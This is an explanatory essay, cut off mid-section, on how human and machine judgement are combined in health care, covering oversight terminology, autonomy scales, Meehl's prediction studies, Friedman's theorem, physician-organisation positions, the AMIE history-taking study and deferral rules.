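# Combining human and machine judgement in health care: who should decide what, from screening to follow-up

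## What "human in the loop" means in health care

A human is "in the loop" of an automated system when a person must review or approve the machine's output before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist may sign a scan report that software drafted, or a nurse may confirm a dose that a computer suggested. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea to the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s, when Norbert Wiener argued that people need ways to watch an automatic system and act on what they see. Health systems, regulators and professional bodies now usually rely on it to address the risks of medical AI, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But a patient who learns that a human is in the loop still does not know what that person checks, how long the check takes, or whether it improves the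 result.

### One patient's path

The care cycle is the series of stages a patient goes through: prevention and screening, intake and triage (working out how urgently someone needs to be seen), diagnosis, choice of treatment, and monitoring and follow-up. Records and payment decisions accompany every stage. A machine may already have analysed something at any of these points.

Suppose a woman of 58 goes for a routine mammogram. Software scores the image for signs of cancer before a radiologist opens it. The score is high, the clinic calls her back, and a triage program puts her referral near the top of the queue. During the appointment, a transcription system drafts the doctor's note. After the biopsy, an image-analysis program counts dividing cells on the slide, and the pathologist reads that count alongside the tissue. A decision-support system lists drug regimens that suit the tumour and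 her kidney function, and the oncologist picks one. Her insurer must approve the drug before paying for it, a step known in the United States as prior authorization. *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* (Payne, Chen and Longhurst, 2026) lists this step among the tasks that predictive analytics can speed up. Once she is home, a sensor transmits her temperature, and the hospital gets an alert if the readings suggest an infection.

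The patient is invented, but these uses of AI are fairly ordinary. In *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) found AI working under human review in imaging, decision support and patient monitoring. Seven machine analyses have fed into this patient's care, and a different person is responsible for nearly every one. The radiologist knows there is a score to question, but the clerk who books the referral may not.

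Most of those programs are narrow AI, meaning a developer built and tested each for one defined task. The note-writer is more likely to be general-purpose AI, which attempts any task someone describes in words. Such systems usually run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text. The same model could draft the note, propose a diagnosis and write the appeal if the insurer refuses to pay.

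A mammogram scorer can be tested against a right answer, and two numbers describe how well it does. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women, of whom 10 have cancer, with a program that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The program finds 9 of the 10 cancers. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy women, so the clinic calls back 108 women, and one in twelve of them has cancer. Lowering the score that triggers a recall would catch more cancers but raise more false alarms. A claim that software is "more accurate than radiologists" therefore means little unless we know which errors were counted. No single pair of numbers can describe a general-purpose model, because its error rate changes with the task and even with the wording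 of the request.

A human reviewer can err in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a radiologist may overlook a lump she would normally have noticed because the software scored the image as clear. Automation neglect is the tendency to give the output less weight than its accuracy deserves, as when she dismisses a correct alarm. Telling her to trust the software less might correct automation bias but worsen automation neglect.

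### Who is in whose loop?

A human is "on the loop" when the machine acts while a person supervises and can step in, and "out of the loop" when the machine's output takes effect without supervision. However, Lazaros and colleagues found no standard terminology across the field, and they describe the monitoring in on-the-loop systems as optional, which is much weaker than supervision. They also report a scheme that places people over, under and along the loop.

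*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives clear examples from clinical trials. In one, an AI system selects candidates for a trial and a researcher confirms each selection against the patient's medical history, so the researcher is in the loop. In another, a system processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes on only those it cannot code or whose seriousness is in doubt. The staff who receive those reports are on the loop. The paper adds a further category, "human in command", for cases where people hold ultimate authority over the system. Its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions, and it is hard to see how that differs from being in the loop.

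It also matters whether a doctor sees the machine's answer before or after forming a view. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, treat these as separate categories. They had two human reviewers and six language models classify 15 trials from their public registry records. The consensus put 13 of the 15 in the group where the AI output comes first and the human then decides. The sample is small and hand-picked, so this proportion is not an estimate for medicine at large. The classifiers disagreed most on whether humans were on the loop and whether the human had judged before seeing the AI output. This suggests that even a careful reader often can't work out the human's role from a trial's public record.

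Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, think the standard phrase is misleading in a more basic way. They reserve "human in the loop" for systems in which the machine decides and people help it, such as a video recommender that people correct when it shows something unsuitable. When a person decides and the software helps, they call it "AI in the loop". In their example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for pain in a diabetic patient's injured knee, and the software points out the diabetes and suggests a second look. The physician may answer that relieving acute pain comes first, or may admit that the patient never mentioned diabetes and change the prescription. People and software exchange information in both kinds of system, but this physician would go on treating patients if somebody switched the software off.

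In their vocabulary, a human in the loop assists a machine that decides. Hospitals generally use the same words in their policies to promise that a human will decide with the machine's help. How a system should be tested also depends on who decides. The machine's accuracy is a fair measure of the system if the machine decides, but it is of little use on its own if the physician does. In that case, the test should compare what happens to patients when physicians have the software and when they do not.

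A single area of medicine can contain both arrangements. Natarajan and colleagues consider drug-interaction checks well enough defined to automate, but not general diagnosis, which includes those checks. They also observe that foundation models, the large models behind most general-purpose AI, fit more easily into the arrangement in which the AI is the primary actor and people monitor it.

### Levels of autonomy

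Another way to describe these systems is by how far the machine goes before a person must act. Many scales describe this, and they do not match. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels, and *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) has six, from no AI to AI that does everything without human involvement.

The scale tied to billing comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for their services. The AMA's *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI* explains its three categories of AI services: assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Assistive software detects something relevant but draws no conclusion. Augmentative software analyses or quantifies, and a clinician still interprets the result. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches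 its own conclusion. The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* divides the autonomous category by what a physician must do to put the software's conclusion into effect or to stop it. A revision in May 2026 sharpened the definitions, and the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the core structure did not change.

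*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered studies, adds a level below all of these, called silent mode, in which the software runs on real patients but the care team never sees the output. At the top of the scale, it includes a registered randomised trial in which a learning algorithm sets the dose of ciprofol, an anaesthetic, during surgical abortion, with no anaesthesiologist involved in the individual dosing decisions.

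The table below puts silent mode under the AMA's levels and gives a clinical example for each.

| Level | What the machine does | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Produces output that no clinician sees | A hospital runs a new sepsis score in the background to check it against what happens to patients |
| Assistive | Detects, without drawing a conclusion | Software marks a spot on a mammogram for the radiologist to interpret |
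| Augmentative | Measures or analyses; a clinician interprets | Software calculates from an ultrasound how much blood the heart pumps per beat |
| Autonomous I | Reaches a conclusion; a clinician must act to implement it | Software diagnoses diabetic eye disease from a photograph, and a doctor makes the referral |
| Autonomous II | Starts the next step, with an alert and a chance to override | A system books the specialist appointment unless a clinician cancels it |
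| Autonomous III | Starts treatment; a clinician must take the initiative to contest it | An algorithm adjusts an anaesthetic infusion during an operation |

Does autonomous AI, meaning AI whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case, exist in ordinary care? The literature gives flatly different answers. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study of people who build, install and use clinical AI, concludes that fully autonomous systems do not exist in clinical settings. One participant rated current products "0% autonomous". Yet Abramoff, Tobey and Char, in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, describe diagnostic systems that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes the medical liability. Their example is the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. (Digital Diagnostics, which hosts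 the article, sells such a system, so it has an interest in the label.)

The disagreement is mostly about the scope of the task. No product runs a patient's care from the first image to the follow-up visit. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* requires this for its top level and finds that no current system fully reaches it. But a product can autonomously answer one question about one photograph while a doctor handles everything that follows. For this reason, *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, warns against giving a system a single autonomy label. It recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow runs without human input, and who can override the system and remains accountable.

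### Meehl, Friedman and an often misquoted theorem

Psychologists compared human judgement with formulas long before this software existed. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the facts mentally. In the statistical method, a fixed rule combines them, so the same facts always produce the same prediction. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. In every one, the rule did at least as well as the experts, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

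In a 1941 study, Wittman compared the predictions of a 30-item scale with those of psychiatric staff about which patients with schizophrenia would improve after electroshock therapy. The items came from each patient's history and psychiatric examination, and Wittman assigned their weights by judgement. The staff made their predictions at a conference before treatment began. Among patients who went into remission, the scale was right for 90% and the staff for 52%. Among those who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Many of the items were vague clinical impressions, so the scale still depended on people's observations, but it combined them more accurately than the staff did.

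Grove and Meehl then collected 136 studies of health and behaviour. They counted one side as better only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The rule did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. Those 8 had nothing obvious in common, so they did not point to a field where experts reliably do better. The rule achieved these results even though the clinicians had more information in most of the 136 studies. Its average advantage was modest, though. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put it at about 10% in accuracy, and *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate.

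This record supports only limited conclusions. The judges included parole boards and admissions committees as well as doctors. The studies compared a person with a rule, and did not test how well a person would do after seeing the rule's answer. Grove and Meehl also excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge the hard cases while the rule had to predict them all. That was fair for their purpose, but it means the tally doesn't show how well it works to send easy cases to the machine and hard ones to a person. They had little patience with colleagues who claimed to "use both" methods, arguing that someone who must make a prediction about one patient still has to combine the facts one way or the other.

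The more hopeful tradition comes from Charles Friedman, who in 2009 proposed what he called the fundamental theorem of biomedical informatics, the study of how information is used in medicine and biology. As Payne and colleagues report, the theorem holds that someone who works with a source of information will do "better" than "that same person unassisted". It compares a doctor using a computer with the same doctor without one, not with the computer alone.

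Later writers often make Friedman's theorem much stronger by adding that the human and computer together do better than the computer alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), for example, gives the theorem as the claim that human and computer combined "will outperform either alone". Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of a set of cases correctly, an AI system 90%, and the doctor using the system 80%. Friedman's version holds because the doctor does better with the system than without it, but the restated version fails because the system does better still on its own. This stronger requirement, that the pair does better than the better of the two alone, is called complementarity.

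The same article reports that AI systems can outperform humans who have access to those systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, and says that such results contradict the theorem. They contradict the restatement, but they are consistent with Friedman's original wording, provided the doctors did better with the AI than without it. Payne and colleagues are more careful. They quote the original and then openly propose an extension, that a learning health system that keeps adjusting how people and AI work together will outperform "humans or AI alone". They offer this as a viewpoint and report no data of their own to test it.

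Maojo and Kulikowski (2013), in *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and isn't'*, objected that even the modest version is an intuitive hypothesis rather than a mathematical theorem, because nobody can deduce it from anything. They pointed out that computers can make people's work worse when introduced into badly organised workplaces. Finding out whether a particular doctor does better with a particular program requires trying it.

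### Four views

There are four views on the clinician's role when AI is used. The first is that clinicians should make every decision and AI should only inform them. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* takes this position, treating AI "just as a supporting tool at the disposal of humans". The second is that machines should take the analytical tasks or cases they handle best and clinicians should take the rest. The third goes further and would let AI settle some well-tested decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Holders of the fourth view doubt that a clinician's check catches enough errors to rely on, and would make institutions and developers responsible for safety. The scholar Ben Green, quoted by Kandikatla and Radeljić, similarly argued in 2022 for "a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight".

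## The case for clinicians deciding, with AI as an aid

The view that clinicians should decide, with AI only informing them, is close to official doctrine among American physicians. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not "an autonomous decision-maker". In October six physician organisations, including those of family doctors, paediatricians and surgeons, issued a joint statement, which the American College of Physicians (ACP) published as *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). The profession prefers the word "augmented" because it implies that the software adds to a doctor's intelligence and does not replace it.

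Supporters of this view argue that clinicians know things that are not in the record, that the right treatment depends on the patient's values, that someone must accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome, and that patients want a human. Supporters differ on how much they would leave to the machine.

### How far the machine may go

The fullest statement is the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework released in August with the Digital Medicine Society, a non-profit. It gives physicians five lasting responsibilities: keeping patients' trust, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in practice, overseeing technology and preparing the next generation. The AMA writes that physicians should help determine which work stays with them and which work other staff, patients or technology can safely support, but it does not aim "to preserve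 every task physicians perform today".

The framework does not list such tasks, so a hospital cannot use it to find out whether software may clear normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It is much clearer about who should lead the discussion. In the accompanying *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role*, patients define what care should achieve, developers build the tools, governments and insurers arrange the money and rules, and physicians lead the design of care. The AMA represents physicians, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

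The ACP, which has 163,000 members in internal medicine, was more specific in 2024, when it recommended that AI be "limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". Centor, Daneshvar and Pandita (2024), in *Annals On Call*, present the policy paper behind that recommendation. According to the paper, AI may sometimes outperform clinicians, but a physician's training and observations must remain central because flawed data can produce flawed outputs that mislead doctors. This reason is weak by itself, because flawed data mislead unaided doctors too, and because the same paper reports that experts over-rely on automated systems as readily as beginners do and that training hardly helps.

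The College's second paper, which the ACP (2026) announced in August, relies more on the relationship between doctor and patient. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the paper argues that AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate their values over time or form a therapeutic alliance with them. But epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) reports that the College would accept autonomous AI in rare cases, for simple, low-risk decisions, provided that a clinician can always be brought in.

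Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that physicians aided by AI will give the best care. If he means better care than physicians or AI could give alone, he is predicting complementarity, which trials could disprove.

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue that clinicians should remain responsible for deciding what to do next, however accurate AI's diagnoses become. This position is harder to refute with trials. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at certain tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases and electronic records. Their commentary appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, and UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes it at length.

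### What the record leaves out

A doctor may know that a patient sleeps in his car and has no refrigerator. If nobody has recorded this, software may recommend a drug that must be kept cold. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,005 British general practitioners (GPs) for *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, and one predicted that AI would "miss the social cues and hidden agendas patients have". Parsons and Rodman add that trials and guidelines mostly reflect the kinds of people researchers have studied. But real patients often have several illnesses, or want something other than what the trial measured.

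This also limits what Parsons and Rodman concede about diagnosis. In a written case, somebody has already questioned the patient, noticed what mattered and put it into words. Diagnosing such cases well does not show that an AI system can notice what matters in a patient.

But extra knowledge doesn't guarantee a better decision. The clinicians in Grove and Meehl's studies usually had more information than the statistical rule used, and still rarely beat it. The missing refrigerator is unusually helpful because it rules out one drug and doesn't have to be weighed against anything else. Much of what a doctor knows about a patient is vaguer, such as an impression that he is unlikely to take his pills, and a doctor can easily give such an impression too much weight.

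Software can also use what the doctor knows if the doctor types it into the record, a transcription system captures it from the conversation, or the patient tells the software directly. Wittman's scale likewise used clinicians' observations as its input. The argument is therefore a good reason for someone to meet the patient and pay attention, but a weaker reason for that person to do the analysis. It hardly applies to a screening mammogram, where the radiologist has usually never met the woman and works from images and records, much as the software does.

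### What the patient will accept

The physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino held that clinical judgement requires answering three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) use these questions to argue that AI can help with diagnosis and with listing the options, but that the last question requires a person who can combine the evidence with the patient's values. But they also write that if evidence shows a tool reduces errors, a clinician who declines to use it without justification is failing professionally.

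Take the woman of 58 whose breast cancer began with a routine mammogram. A surgeon has removed the tumour, and the pathologist, the oncologist and the software all agree on the diagnosis. The open question is whether she should have chemotherapy to reduce the risk that the cancer returns. Suppose that, among 100 women like her, the cancer returns within ten years in 12 without chemotherapy and in 10 with it. Suppose also that the drug leaves 20 of the 100 with permanent numbness in their fingers. (These figures are invented, and the example ignores all other side effects.)

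If giving chemotherapy to 100 women prevents 2 recurrences and causes 20 cases of numb fingers, it causes 10 cases of numbness for each recurrence prevented. Chemotherapy is then the better choice for a woman who thinks a recurrence is more than ten times as bad as numb fingers. A retired teacher who dreads a recurrence might consider it twenty times as bad and rightly accept the drug, while a violinist who would lose her living might consider it five times as bad and rightly refuse. A more accurate AI system could improve the estimates, but it could not work out from the tumour how a woman weighs the two harms.

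In the example, the patient has to say how she compares the two harms, because no scan contains that information. The calculation is trivial once she has, so the example does not show that a clinician has to do it. The clinician's role depends on the conversation that leads to her answer. Few patients arrive knowing how many times worse one harm would be for them than the other. The patient in the example may imagine the numbness as a mild tingling, or agree to chemotherapy because her daughter is in the room, and a good doctor would notice and ask again.

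It is unclear whether software could hold that conversation. The ACP thinks that AI cannot appreciate a patient's values over time, but this claim about what machines can do is less secure than the claim that values matter. The GPs who responded to Blease and colleagues disagreed. Many feared a loss of human contact, a few expected AI to help, and one cited a study in which ChatGPT had shown more empathy than doctors. Doctors can also misjudge what a patient wants, or steer her towards what they would choose themselves.

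People also make value judgements before the clinician and patient talk. Whoever sets the score at which a mammogram triggers a recall decides how many false alarms are acceptable to find one more cancer. Centor and colleagues warn that an AI output might exclude a suitable treatment because of its cost. An oncologist who picks from a list that omits going without chemotherapy may not think to offer it. If clinicians and patients are to make the value judgements, they need a say in how the software is built as well as in how its output is used. The ACP also asks for this.

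Some people defend the clinician's role in treatment simply because AI is not yet good at it. Evidence from gastroenterology supports this. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, found that the evidence was strongest for software that spots polyps during colonoscopy, while AI for choosing treatments in inflammatory bowel disease remains largely experimental. Better detection also does not always find more of the disease that matters. In a Spanish screening programme, the software helped doctors find more small growths, but they found advanced ones in 34.8% of procedures with AI and 34.6% without.

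But this defence could stop holding as the software improves. An opinion article in *JAMA* in August 2026 argued that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at prescribing treatments and managing chronic disease, as well as at diagnosis (reported in Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

### Who answers for the decision

Parsons and Rodman's argument would still hold after such improvements, since it does not depend on how accurate diagnosis is. Managing a patient's care, which for them includes choosing tests, treatments and follow-up, has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks this patient should take. Good care will therefore sometimes depart from the technically correct answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation". They think a machine cannot, because it has nothing to lose. If the violinist refuses chemotherapy and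 her cancer returns, she may want to ask someone why that had seemed a reasonable choice, and being told that the diagnosis was correct would not answer her question.

Someone can be accountable for a decision without anyone having analysed it. A hospital can compensate a patient for harm from a faulty pump that none of its doctors inspected. Similarly, the creator of the autonomous eye-disease systems that Abramoff and colleagues describe already accepts medical liability for them. The AMA itself would divide liability among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). If patients needed only someone to blame or to pay compensation, a company could fill that role.

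Parsons and Rodman argue that ownership is "real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in how it turns out. So the clinician need not repeat the machine's diagnostic work, but must think through the choice that follows from it. They expect this to improve decisions, because people who must answer for a result weigh the options differently. A doctor who expects to see the patient again will also consider which choices would preserve the relationship if things go badly.

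A doctor's personal stake in the outcome can also distort a decision. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan that protects the doctor more than the patient. Having a stake helps only when what is bad for the doctor is also bad for the patient, and that depends on how courts and employers assign blame.

It is also hard to tell whether a clinician has reasoned at all. The oncologist Johnetta Blakely, interviewed in Gallagher and Blakely's *Keeping Physicians in Charge of Oncology AI* (2026), wants a physician to review every high-stakes order and make the final click, because the order carries the physician's name. But the click looks the same whether the physician thought for ten minutes or not at all. A doctor with forty orders to sign before lunch may be responsible for all of them but have reasoned about very few. By Parsons and Rodman's standard, she does not really own the orders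 she has not reasoned about, so their argument is also an argument against much of what hospitals might call human oversight.

The American College of Physicians wants the use of AI to "respect and promote" physicians' independent judgement, as quoted in RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026). This could mean that doctors form a view before seeing the AI's answer, or only that they are free to reject the answer afterwards. Forming a view first takes more time, but leaves some evidence that the doctor did the thinking.

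Leaving diagnosis to AI may also do more harm than Parsons and Rodman acknowledge. To decide whether the violinist can safely refuse chemotherapy, the oncologist needs to know how certain the diagnosis is and which findings would change it. An oncologist who could no longer judge that herself would have to trust the AI's diagnosis when choosing a treatment. The ACP treats deskilling as an ethical problem for much the same reason: as epocrates reports, patients are harmed when an automated system errs and the physician can no longer catch the error.

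The argument from ownership is strongest where a clinician knows the patient and will see her again, as is usual in treatment and follow-up. It is weaker for screening, and weaker still for payment, because the physician who reviews a claim for an insurer has no relationship with the patient to preserve. The AMA does oppose letting AI replace physician review of coverage decisions, but for different reasons, mainly that patients and doctors deserve an explanation for a refusal and that the decision should rest on current evidence.

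### What clinicians and patients say they want

In a 2026 survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, 99% of respondents said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and 92% thought that AI's greatest value lay in reducing administrative work. None said that AI should manage routine clinical decisions without a physician's oversight. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports these figures but not the number of respondents, so it is hard to tell how rare support for unsupervised AI is among physicians. If 3% of all physicians supported it, a survey of 100 would still have about a one in twenty chance of finding no supporters.

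What physicians do with AI is less tidy. According to Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*, more than 80% of physicians in an AMA survey used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, and 88% were concerned about losing skills. eMarketer reports that, among those who use AI, 30% use it to create treatment plans and only 17% to assist with diagnosis. Parsons and Rodman's division of labour would suggest the opposite, with the machine doing more in diagnosis and less in treatment. (The first category may include routine paperwork as well as real choices between treatments.)

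British GPs were less sure of their views, and most had little experience to base them on. When Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,005 of them through a professional network for doctors in January 2025, about three-quarters had never used generative AI in clinical practice. Among the 611 who left comments, some dreaded being replaced, others thought AI was irrelevant to general practice, and one called it "a force for good". The comments show the range of opinion but not how common each opinion is, because the GPs chose whether to write one.

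There is less evidence from patients, and it is older. Centor and colleagues cite a December 2019 survey of 926 people, in which 95.7% thought it important to be told when AI had played a big role in their diagnosis or treatment, and 86.5% when it had played a small one. Misdiagnosis by AI concerned 91.5% of respondents, and about 70% were concerned that AI would mean less time with clinicians. The survey took place almost three years before ChatGPT was released, and people who want to be told about AI do not necessarily want a human to decide.

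The ACP's 2026 paper cites another survey, in which nearly 60% of Americans expressed unease. Psychiatric Times says they were uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI in their own care, while epocrates says they worried that AI would worsen their relationships with clinicians. A patient could hold one of these views without the other. Attitudes may be changing, though. Blakely finds that many of her cancer patients have consulted AI before the appointment, and that they are generally comfortable hearing that an AI tool contributed to her advice. This is one oncologist's impression, but it is based on patients facing real decisions.

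Surveys like these can show what people would accept. That matters even if those people are wrong about the technology, because a patient who distrusts a machine may ignore even good advice from it. But surveys cannot show which arrangement keeps patients healthier. Physicians also have a personal interest in whether physicians should keep final authority.

Whether people would accept treatment from AI depends largely on the alternative they have in mind. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked Owens whether anyone with chest pain would want treatment from a language model in an emergency room. Most people would presumably say no if a doctor were available. But according to the AMA's own roadmap, too many patients face delayed or limited access to care, and some of them might answer differently if the alternative were a long wait. None of the reported survey questions included that choice.

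In focus groups in November 2019, also cited by Centor and colleagues, participants wanted the right to choose AI or to opt out of it. This supports telling patients when AI is involved and letting them ask for a clinician, but it is a poor argument for requiring a clinician's review when a patient would rather have an answer from AI today than wait a month for a doctor's.

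## The case for dividing the work between clinicians and machines

Supporters of dividing the work between clinicians and machines would give each task or case to whichever handles it better. They worry about wasted time as well as errors. A screening radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, while other patients wait for their results. If software can read some of those images as well as she can, her time would do more good elsewhere. A health service can divide the work by task, so that the machine takes the patient's history, for example, and the physician chooses the treatment. It can also divide the work by case, using a rule to assign each scan to either the clinician or the machine.

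### Dividing by task

Lists of what people and machines do best are older than medical AI. In 1951 a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts drew one up for air traffic control, crediting people with perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines with speed, force and repetition. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives a medical version. Clinicians can keep only about four items in working memory and they tire, while software gives the same output for the same input all day. But software can become less accurate without anyone noticing as the patient population changes. Sánchez also hypothesises that clinicians can draw out preferences that nobody has recorded.

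Lists of what people and machines each do best go out of date quickly. Fitts's group assigned pattern perception to people, but software now detects patterns in mammograms. Such lists are also too general to guide a clinic, because "reading scans" covers thousands of different jobs. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* proposes defining an AI system's job by the condition, the phase of care, the setting, the clinician's role and the task. It argues that success in one combination is very weak evidence about any other, and cites an analysis in which fewer than 6% of radiology models kept their original performance when tested on outside data.

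A useful division therefore has to specify which jobs clinicians and machines each do, and when one hands over to the other. The table shows one possible division, from screening to follow-up.

| Stage | Machine's job | Clinician's job | Where the handover falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention and screening | Scores every mammogram and marks suspicious areas | Reads the images and decides whom to recall | When the score passes a set threshold |
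| Intake and triage | Takes the history and drafts a note | Settles the diagnosis and plan | When the interview ends, before the patient hears any advice |
| Diagnosis | Rules out cancer on clear-cut prostate scans | Reads every doubtful or suspicious scan | When the program is not confident that a scan is negative |
| Choice of treatment | Suggests a dose from blood levels and past doses | Sets the dose, allowing for side effects and the patient's wishes | Before each prescription |
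| Monitoring and follow-up | Checks every reading or message as it arrives | Answers alerts and changes the plan | When a reading or message suggests danger |
| Records and payment | Drafts notes and approves claims that plainly meet the rules | Corrects the notes and decides the disputed claims | When the note needs a signature, or a claim fails the rules |

It is not always obvious when a machine should hand over to a clinician. *DoC* (2026) tests a model that follows an emergency conversation and either commits to a diagnosis or waits for more information. After the first 30% of each of 60 simulated conversations, the model had the right diagnosis in 70% of cases, against 61.7% for a clinician certified as an emergency medical technician. By the end, the clinician was right in 90% and the model in 80%. These results suggest using the model's early diagnosis as a prompt and leaving the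 final one to the clinician. But the study included only one clinician, who judged the model's behaviour harmful in 20 of the 60 conversations.

Machines often still have only a small role in treatment. The Mayo Clinic is developing a tool that recommends doses of tacrolimus, a drug that stops the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026) report in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* that it was 70–80% accurate when 15 clinicians tried it in a simulation. At that level of accuracy, a clinician has to check every dose, so the tool saves some arithmetic but leaves the clinician with most of the responsibility.

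A machine that only summarises data can still influence the clinician's part of the work, because it affects what the clinician looks at first. Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, gave 16 health professionals a year of invented data on blood pressure, sleep and exercise. A language model summarised the data but could not recommend treatment. Its averages had a mean error of about 4%. The professionals liked the quick overview and used it as the starting point for their own exploration of the data.

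### An AI that takes the history

The most detailed test of division by task used Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients and proposes diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built a "guardrailed" version that takes the history but must not give the patient a diagnosis or a plan. A separate program checks each reply for medical advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, AMIE drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews both alongside the transcript when convenient, then either sends the message, edited or unedited, or asks for a follow-up consultation.

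Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario was run by text three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians were barred from giving advice, and the supervising physicians did not know who had done the interview. AMIE asked about 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners thought important, compared with 40% for the early-career physicians and 52% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. After the supervising physician's review, the leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios with AMIE, 53.3% with the early-career physicians, and 63.3% with the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

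The supervising physicians' review was less impressive. Their edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of AMIE's scenarios, and made it worse in 21.7%. Independent physicians rated the supervisor's decision favourably in only half of the scenarios. A supervisor also can't review the answer to a question AMIE never asked, though a careful one could notice the gap and call the patient.

Supervision took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text, but the figure for full consultations comes from an earlier study. Most of the researchers worked for Google, and they acknowledge that the set-up probably understates what clinicians can do, since few practise by text or without giving advice. Adam Rodman, a co-author, holds that clinicians own a decision only if they reason about it. AMIE's message was sent, sometimes after edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, but that figure does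 not measure how much the clinicians reasoned.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE took histories from real patients with urgent concerns at an academic primary care clinic and discussed possible diagnoses with them. Its diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to the physicians', although it had no access to medical records. The study tested whether the arrangement was workable and was too limited to establish that it is safe.

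### Dividing by case

When both parties can do the same job, a deferral rule decides who gets which patient. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes the aim as keeping the total cost of errors and of the expert's time as low as possible. For each case *x*, the rule is:

Send *x* to the clinician if *C*(*x*) + *t*(*x*) < *M*(*x*)

Here *C*(*x*) is the clinician's expected loss on the case, *t*(*x*) is the cost of the clinician's time, and *M*(*x*) is the machine's expected loss. An expected loss is the harm a mistake would do multiplied by the chance of making it.

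Suppose a screening service counts one radiologist's reading of a mammogram as a cost of 1 and a missed cancer as a loss of 4,000. Two radiologists reading together find 75% of cancers. (The example ignores false alarms for simplicity.) If an exam has a probability *p* of showing cancer, clearing it unread has an expected loss of 4,000*p*. Sending it to the radiologists has an expected loss of 2 for the readings plus 1,000*p*, because they would still miss a quarter of the cancers. The two options are equal when *p* is 1 in 1,500. The machine should therefore clear exams below that probability and send the rest to the radiologists.

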